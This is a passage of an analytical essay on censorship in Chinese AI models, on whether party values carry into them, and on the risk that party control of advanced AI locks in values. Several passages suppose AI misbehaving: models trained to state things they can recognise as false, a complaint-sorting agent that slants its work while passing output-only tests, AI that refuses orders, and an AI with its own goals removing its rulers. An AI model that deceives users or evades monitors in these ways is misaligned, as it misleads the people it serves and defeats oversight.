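The evidence conflicts on whether the censorship carries over through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Naseh and colleagues in which models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 inherited its censorship. But *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports a contrary result from the American company CTGT, which distilled a model from DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts. The DeepSeek model responded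 that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model described "internment-type facilities".

CTGT sells distilled models and tested only one pair, so its result may not be typical. Both findings could be right if the outcome depends on the new model's earlier training and the outputs used to distill it. Casademunt and colleagues noticed that a version of R1 built on Meta's Llama produced far fewer falsehoods than the original, and suggested that the uncensored Llama model underneath might be the reason.

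Official framing may be harder to remove than refusals. A developer can easily spot a refusal and train it away, but a one-sided account of religion in China looks like a normal answer to anyone who doesn't know the subject. Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, some of them new products built on Chinese originals, and found official guidance in all of them. They also report that "uncensored" versions of DeepSeek answered forbidden questions but kept much of the party's framing, though their study was qualitative, so they couldn't measure how much remained.

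### Do the models have a different morality?

Researchers know much less about the third layer. A model that won't discuss Tiananmen might give the same advice as an American model about a lying husband or a dying parent. To find out, researchers would have to give several Chinese and several American models moral problems unrelated to China, in both Chinese and English, and check whether the answers differed more between the two countries than among models from the same country.

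The studies of political questions provide only weak evidence. Liu and colleagues compared 58 requests for help with political harms, such as rigging an election or planning a coup, with equally serious requests that were not political. Chinese models seemed to refuse the political ones somewhat more, relative to American models, but the difference could easily have been chance, and it disappeared when two American models were left out. With only eight models, the study could also have missed a real difference. And we can infer little about a model's views on marriage or honesty from whether it will help with a coup.

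American developers would accept much of the national standard. The risks it lists include discrimination by sex, age, religion or health, defamation, and harm to a person's mental health. But people who agree on the wording can disagree about what it covers. One sample question treats academic research that invokes historical trauma as a possible source of ethnic hatred, while many historians outside China would call such research ordinary scholarship.

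Shared training data is a likely reason for any similarity. Developers in both countries use large amounts of public text, including books, encyclopedias and forum discussions, which contain millions of moral judgements that nobody in government wrote. OpenAI has also accused DeepSeek of training on its models' outputs, which would have passed on some of OpenAI's choices about how a chatbot should behave. The Chinese standard permits foreign data as long as developers balance it with domestic data. Its filters remove what regulators consider harmful, but most advice about a lying husband would pass.

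Shared training data can also carry the party's views into American models. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), published in Nature, found that extra training on Chinese state-coordinated media made a freely available model's answers about China's institutions and leaders more favourable. Commercial models also gave more favourable answers in Chinese than in English. *AI models can't hallucinate away Chinese censorship* (Osmonbekov, 2026) named GPT-4o and Claude Opus among them. No Chinese regulator had to approve these models, but decades of censorship had already shaped the Chinese text they learned from.

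Part of the difference between languages therefore comes from the available text rather than from deliberate training. But Pan and Xu found larger differences between Chinese and foreign models than between the two languages within a model, so the available text does not explain everything. Nobody has established how much of the models' moral similarity comes from shared data. Researchers could learn more by comparing models from both countries before and after fine-tuning. If the models started out alike and then diverged, the cause would be the fine-tuning rather than the text they were first trained on.

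### Censorship or a way to instil values

This evidence can be read as showing that China censors narrowly and otherwise leaves its models' values alone. The standard turns twelve positive values into eight kinds of forbidden content, and doesn't test whether a model is friendly or dedicated. The refusals mostly concern China and organising people. The models still retain much of the information they withhold, and other developers can sometimes undo the training that makes them withhold it. Qwen also used official framing relatively rarely in the CEIAS test, which suggests that a company can satisfy regulators without filling its model's answers with slogans.

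The other reading is that China has built a working system for putting a ruling party's values into AI and has so far used it mainly for censorship. Officials can already influence the training data, the fine-tuning examples, the test questions and the decision to release a model. To add a new value, they would need new examples and questions, and the standard already tells developers to update their question banks every month. Official framing has also spread to answers about Australia and Estonia, which shows that training can affect topics far from those regulators care about most.

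The evidence supports the second reading for political speech, where the system already changes models themselves as well as the services built on them. It does not show that the system has given Chinese models a distinct morality, or that Chinese officials have seriously tried to. Even narrow censorship may have wider effects, though, because developers are training some models to say things that those models can recognise as false. If this behaviour spread beyond Chinese politics, a model might also mislead users about a failed medical test or a mistake in its own code, which would harm the party's goals as well as the users'.

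The current tests would also be a poor way to put values into more capable AI, because they cover only what a model says. Suppose an AI agent sorted complaints for a city government and always put those about senior officials last. It might never write a forbidden sentence, so it could pass every test in the standard, whether or not its designers intended this. To control such an agent, regulators would have to decide how it should treat officials and citizens, then monitor its work over weeks.

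The regulation of AI companions may show sooner whether the party wants to go beyond narrow censorship. The final rules extend the familiar bans to private conversations, where people ask about love, duty and family more often than about party leaders. If the CAC began to test whether companions told young women to have children for the good of the nation, it would be regulating moral advice, and the system would be much harder to describe as narrow censorship.

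## What party control of advanced AI could mean for long-term values

The CAC could rewrite its chatbot rules next year, and a later leadership could repeal them. However, some researchers worry about value lock-in, a state in which one set of values controls the future and nobody can change it. *What is lock-in?*, a collection of definitions, includes a broad one that covers any feature of the world that is very likely to last a very long time. It also includes a narrower one by the physicist Jess Riedel, who imagines an AI that makes the highest decisions in the world and whose values never change.

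Applied to China, the worry combines four claims:

1. Advanced AI could let whoever controls it rule indefinitely.
2. The party's leaders might be the people who control it.
3. Their values would then stay the same.
4. Those values are worse than the ones that would otherwise prevail.

The worry depends on all four being true, so it is less likely than any one of them. If each had a 50 percent chance, given the ones before it, all four would be true about 6 percent of the time. That would still be a high risk of a mistake that nobody could undo.

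### How one ruler's values could last

Rulers usually lose power when they die, when soldiers or officials stop obeying them, when the public rebels, or when a foreign army invades. Protest has not removed the harshest governments. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out that Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and that foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge.

Advanced AI could protect a ruler from most of the other dangers. It could find plotters by reading everyone's messages, and armed robots would not refuse to fire on a crowd. Medicine might eventually keep a ruler alive for centuries, though this is speculation. He may not need to live that long, because AI could enforce his instructions after his death. *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* (William MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) lists such AI-enforced institutions among the routes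 to lasting control. For example, a constitution could give the party permanent rule, and the AI systems running the army, the banks and the power grid could refuse any order that violated it. Later leaders who wanted elections could not hold them.

MacAskill is not confident that any of this will happen. But in the full paper, Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he estimates that the variance in how good the long-term future might be will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. He thinks, in other words, that a good part of what is still undecided about the future may become fixed while people alive today are here to see it.

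The economist Robin Hanson is sceptical of value lock-in. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he replied to an earlier version of the argument, saying that lock-in would require one power to keep its values stable, take over everywhere and impose its will forever. He thinks the only scenario that comes close is one in which an AI improves so suddenly that nobody can respond, and he doubts that this will happen. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, lists lock-in as a weak point of his own case in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*. He calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

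These doubts apply mostly to the idea of one government fixing the values of the whole world. Althaus and colleagues cite a forecast from January 2026 that gave a 74 percent chance that transformative AI would leave the world divided among several powers. In such a world, the party could still fix the values of China's 1.4 billion people, and its nuclear weapons would discourage other countries from intervening. Even if this lasted only 200 years, several generations would spend their whole lives under the party's control.

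Locking in the party's words would not necessarily lock in its values, though, because the party often keeps a phrase while changing its meaning. An AI enforcing "socialism" in 2150 would have to decide what the word required in an economy without human workers, and its answer might not be what the instruction's writer expected.

### Who would control the AI

The party's leaders could lock in their values only if they had an AI this capable and it obeyed them. The leading AI companies are American. Althaus and colleagues say China was about two years behind in mid-2024 and that the gap seems to have narrowed since. They note that a government with skilled hackers might steal a leading model instead of building one.

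However, the party does not have to win a race to get advanced AI. In 2025 a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI, asked *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (CCP means the Chinese Communist Party and USG the US government). One commenter replied that people almost never face a choice between American and Chinese AGI, and are more likely to influence whether China gets AGI six to twelve months after the United States or three to six months after. Unless the United States used its lead to stop China, both governments would end up with the technology, and each could use it at home.

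Another commenter thought it was a mistake to ask what national leaders would do with such an AI before asking whether their country's laboratories could make it do what they intended. An AI with goals of its own might remove the party from power as easily as it might remove anyone else. Far more people study this problem in the United States than in China. The party's fear of losing power gives it a reason to watch its developers closely, but this may not reveal a hidden failure in the AI.

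It also matters whom the AI obeys within the party. If it took orders only from the Standing Committee as a whole, several people would have to agree before it did anything drastic, whereas if it obeyed only Xi, he could decide alone. An official who oversaw its training might even secretly make it loyal to himself, and the values that lasted could then be those of someone unknown to the public.

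### Whether the party's values would change

The party's record is a good reason to doubt that its values would stay the same. It has reversed itself on capitalists, Confucius and much else in less than a century. Anyone predicting in 1970 what the party would believe in 1990 would probably have been badly wrong. Advanced AI would also transform the economy, and a Marxist should expect this to change people's beliefs, including those of the party's leaders.

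But the party changed under pressures that advanced AI might remove. Mao's successors could abandon his economic policies only after he died. They also needed productive farmers and foreign technology to make China stronger, so they had reason to notice that the communes were failing. A ruler whose machines did all the work would depend much less on whether his people were productive or content. The party also never gave up its claim to rule alone, which determines whether anyone can correct its other values.

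Much would depend on whether the ruler asked his AI to carry out his present wishes or to try to work out what he would want if he knew more and had thought about it longer. Some researchers have proposed the second goal as safer. Althaus and colleagues argue that it would fail with a fanatic, because he does not want to learn that he is wrong. He might want an AI to help him become more devout, or to change the world until it matched his beliefs.

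The difference between pragmatism and dogmatism would matter most here. A pragmatic ruler would ask his AI which of his policies were failing and want an honest answer, while a dogmatic one would ask it to defend them. Xi might do both, since he has changed economic policies that went badly but treats doubt about communism as a lack of faith. Even a thoroughly pragmatic ruler might never ask whether his goals were right, and his AI might not raise the question.

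### A comfortable future that stops improving

If the party did fix its values in place, life might still be fairly good for most people. Leaders who knew nobody could overthrow them would have less to fear from criticism, and might let people say more than they can now. Central planning has usually failed because planners could not gather what millions of buyers and sellers knew, but an advanced AI perhaps could, and it would be unlikely to repeat the Great Leap Forward. If AI made China immensely rich, leaders could also give everyone a comfortable life while sacrificing very little themselves.

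This picture may be too hopeful. Authoritarian governments have seldom relaxed just because they were secure, and Xi's purges grew after he had filled the Standing Committee with allies. Permission to complain is also worth less if complaints can't change anything. The treatment of Uyghurs and Tibetans looks like a minor flaw only when weighed against the total welfare of trillions of future people. Anyone who thinks persecution is wrong whatever the total will judge such a future much more harshly.

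Even in the hopeful version, people would lose most of what further moral progress could bring. If the rulers of 1800 had been able to make their values permanent, slavery might still be legal and women might have few rights. Present values probably contain errors just as serious. Future societies may have to decide questions such as what they owe to animals, or to computer programs that can suffer. They are more likely to find good answers if many people can argue, experiment and change the law. Open argument would help even if there is no moral truth to discover, because a settlement that survives it is likely to be acceptable to more people. If civilisation lasted for millions of years, the difference between a fairly good society and an excellent one would be enormous.

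The obstacle to moral progress in China is much more likely to be the party's control over debate than Chinese culture, although some people make this argument as if moral progress were a Western speciality. China has its own traditions of moral thought. More than two thousand years before the utilitarians, the Mohists taught that people should care impartially for everyone and judge actions by their benefits. A 2011 study by the political scientist Christian Welzel, cited by a commenter in the LessWrong discussion, compared values such as personal autonomy, gender equality and free expression in 87 countries. Japan scored higher than the United States and Britain, and the gap between Asia and the West disappeared once Welzel allowed for education and access to knowledge. Taiwan shares much of China's culture and has become a liberal democracy.

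### American control as the alternative

Those values also have to be worse than the likely alternative, which could be rule by a few American executives or a president rather than a democracy. Whoever controlled a superintelligent AI could evade courts, elections and newspapers in any country. One commenter on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argued that if the United States won the race, it would by default stop being a liberal democracy because a chief executive or a board would be giving the orders, though the commenter thought the government might step in first.

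Some participants in the LessWrong discussion expected a communist party to share the gains from AI more equally. They pointed out that American wages had stagnated for decades while the very rich became richer. Others replied that Xi opposes what he calls welfarism and has preferred to subsidise strategic industries rather than help households spend more. Both sides were judging by how these countries behave while they still need workers. If AI did all the work, a government could neglect people without losing any output. Unemployed Americans would still have votes, at least while elections continued to matter, but unemployed Chinese people would have to rely on the threat of unrest or on their leaders' goodwill, for which the party's communist name is weak evidence.

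Another participant warned against treating countries as having a single set of values, because values vary more within countries than between them. DeepSeek, for instance, gave its models away while several American companies kept theirs secret. This is a fair point about companies and citizens, but it is less reassuring about governments. If one or two people took control, their values would matter far more than their nationality.

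The American system still has the advantage that leaders trying to entrench themselves would have to defeat Congress, the courts, the states, rival companies and the next election, and some of their own staff would probably go to the press. A Chinese leader would face few such obstacles, because the party has already removed most of them. American control is therefore probably safer, but how much safer depends on whether American institutions keep working. The advantage would be small if a company or president could get around them before anyone noticed.

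### Fanatical rulers

A comfortable but stagnant future assumes that the rulers would want most people to live tolerably well. Some rulers have wanted the opposite. Althaus and colleagues define ideological fanaticism as a combination of three things:

- complete certainty about facts and morals
- a belief that one's own side is sacred and its enemies are evil beyond redemption
- readiness to do anything for the cause, however violent

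Dogmatism is only the first of these. An economist can be dogmatic about lowering taxes without hating anyone or being a fanatic. All three together are much more dangerous, because certainty stops people from reconsidering, hatred gives them a reason to do harm, and the third removes their limits.

Althaus and colleagues judge that fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, including those under Stalin, Mao and Hitler. They estimate that fanatical groups and governments caused 69 percent of deaths from mass violence in this period. They counted only intentional mass killing, not accidental famines, because they wanted to know what people choose to do when they have power. They acknowledge that they aren't historians and that many of their classifications are debatable. One critic objected that the Mongols killed enormous numbers of people without thinking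 their enemies evil, and that large imbalances of power are dangerous whatever the stronger side believes. If the critic is right, a leadership that isn't fanatical could still do terrible things with advanced AI.

Althaus and colleagues consider only the governments of Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan, which together rule about 2 percent of the world's people, clearly fanatical. They leave China out because they consider its present leaders pragmatic and credit them with greatly reducing poverty. They also note that the regime is secular and that its territorial claims seem limited. They still count it among the authoritarian governments with worrying tendencies, partly because it opposes democratic principles.

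The evidence on Xi mostly supports this judgement. He is certain that communism will win in the end, but not about how to get there. Party documents describe hostile foreign forces and Western infiltration, yet Xi negotiates with American presidents and does not treat Americans as a people to be destroyed. The strongest evidence against the judgement is the mass detention of Uyghurs, which shows that the leadership will use severe coercion against a whole ethnic group, though it has not adopted the unlimited violence of the worst regimes.

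Several things could change this. An authoritarian government can become totalitarian fairly easily, because it already has the police, the censors and the party cells. Althaus and colleagues also warn that national humiliation can feed extremism, as it did in Germany after the First World War. Chinese schools already teach that foreigners humiliated the country for a century, and losing a war over Taiwan could make people far angrier about it. Rapid change can also push people towards simple and hateful explanations, and AI could cause more rapid change than any earlier technology.

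A fourth danger is what Althaus and colleagues call a purity spiral, in which people compete to prove their loyalty by taking ever more extreme positions. This happened in the Cultural Revolution, when anyone who urged restraint risked becoming the next target. Chinese officials today also compete to display loyalty, and the purges have given them more reason to, but for now they mostly repeat slogans. The spiral would become dangerous if a leader began to reward cruelty. True believers are probably a minority of party members, but the danger would remain if the leader were one of them, and nobody knows who will succeed Xi.

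### A survey about eternal punishment

The worst outcome Althaus and colleagues consider is a ruler using advanced AI to punish enemies forever. To find out how many people might want this, they surveyed 3,082 adults in China, the United States, Britain, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. They kept the 1,084 who passed two attention checks, said they had answered honestly, gave a plausible age and did not badly contradict themselves. People contradicted themselves if, for example, they said that 80 percent of humanity deserved very happy lives and 60 percent deserved unbearable pain forever.

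The main measure counted only people who gave all three of the following answers. They agreed that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. They also chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1 percent of humanity deserved this.

| Countries | Agreed that we should create hell | Met all three conditions |
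|---|---|---|
| United States and Britain | 18–20% | 11–14% |
| Pakistan | 51% | About 11% |
| China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey | 51–57% | 19–25% |

The large difference between the two columns shows how unreliable a single answer can be. Careless respondents distort the strict measure less. Someone who clicked at random would have about a three in seven chance of agreeing about hell and a one in eleven chance of choosing "forever", so only about 4 percent of random clickers would meet all three conditions.

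A critic of the survey pointed to a table in which a quarter of Chinese respondents seemed to think that at least 58 percent of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever. The researchers explained that the table included people who had failed the attention checks. Among Chinese respondents who passed, a quarter put the figure at 10 percent or more. The critic replied that if so many Chinese participants had answered carelessly, the remaining answers were probably less reliable than the American and British ones. The researchers answered that their main results were nearly the same with or without the checks.

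That answer covers random clicking but not every kind of careless response. Some people tend to agree with whatever they read and pick the strongest option, and they could meet all three conditions without wanting anyone to suffer. The British and American participants also came through a different recruitment company from the others, so part of the gap between countries may come from who signed up. Only 13 percent of the Pakistani sample passed the checks. The 1,084 people average about 180 per country, and even a perfect random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 6 points.

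The survey is therefore decent evidence that a noticeable minority in every country endorses extreme punishment, at least in the abstract. It is much weaker evidence that this minority is larger in China than in the United States. Saying yes on a website is also easy, and many respondents may have meant only that they hate evil people. Althaus and colleagues reply that a powerful AI could make acting on such a wish almost as easy as answering a question about it.

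### One ruler compared with a whole population

These results complicate the case for giving the public more influence over AI. If China's leaders were less vengeful or less nationalistic than ordinary citizens, giving citizens more say could make policy harsher. Nobody has measured how vengeful the party elite is. Party members hold more liberal views than the public on several subjects, but not on Taiwan, and their opinions are a poor guide to those of their leaders. Still, the possibility is serious enough that we can't assume a more democratic China would choose kinder values for its AI.

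Comparing the average opinions of the two groups is not enough, because a single ruler can be far from the average. Suppose researchers could score people from 0 to 100 on how harshly they want to treat their enemies. In this invented example, the public averages 50 and the elite a milder 40. Scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds of people fall within 20 points of their group's average.

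| Whose values decide | Expected score | Chance of a score above 60 | Chance of a score above 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leader chosen at random from the elite | 40 | 16% | 2% |
| The average of seven such leaders | 40 | Less than 1% | Almost zero |
| The average of 1,000 random citizens | 50 | Almost zero | Almost zero |

The single leader would be milder than the average citizen 69 percent of the time. But he would have a 2 percent chance of being extremely harsh, while the citizens' average would almost never move more than 2 points from 50. Averaging reduces the variation because unusually harsh and unusually mild people cancel out. The standard deviation of the average of n independent people is 20 divided by the square root of n, which is about 8 for seven people and less than 1 for a thousand.

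The 2 percent may be too low because it treats rulers as random members of the elite. Real rulers have won a long and sometimes brutal competition, which may favour ruthless people. State media can also shift many citizens' values in the same direction. If state media made everyone 20 points harsher, the average would rise by 20 points, however many people were counted. Popular influence therefore protects a country from one person's unusual values but not from a mistake that most people share.

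Being able to correct a bad choice of leader matters as much as how likely that choice is. If China replaced its leader every ten years, the chance that at least one of the ten leaders in a century would score above 80 would be about 21 percent, compared with 2 percent for a single permanent leader. Replacing leaders makes it more likely that the country will have a terrible ruler at some point, but each would be gone within a decade, while people under a terrible permanent ruler could not expect that rule to end in their lifetimes or their descendants'.

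Even without elections, seven leaders who could overrule one another would remove much of this danger, but only if they were independent. The current Standing Committee has seven members, but most owe their careers to Xi, so its collective judgement may be much closer to the first row of the table than to the second.
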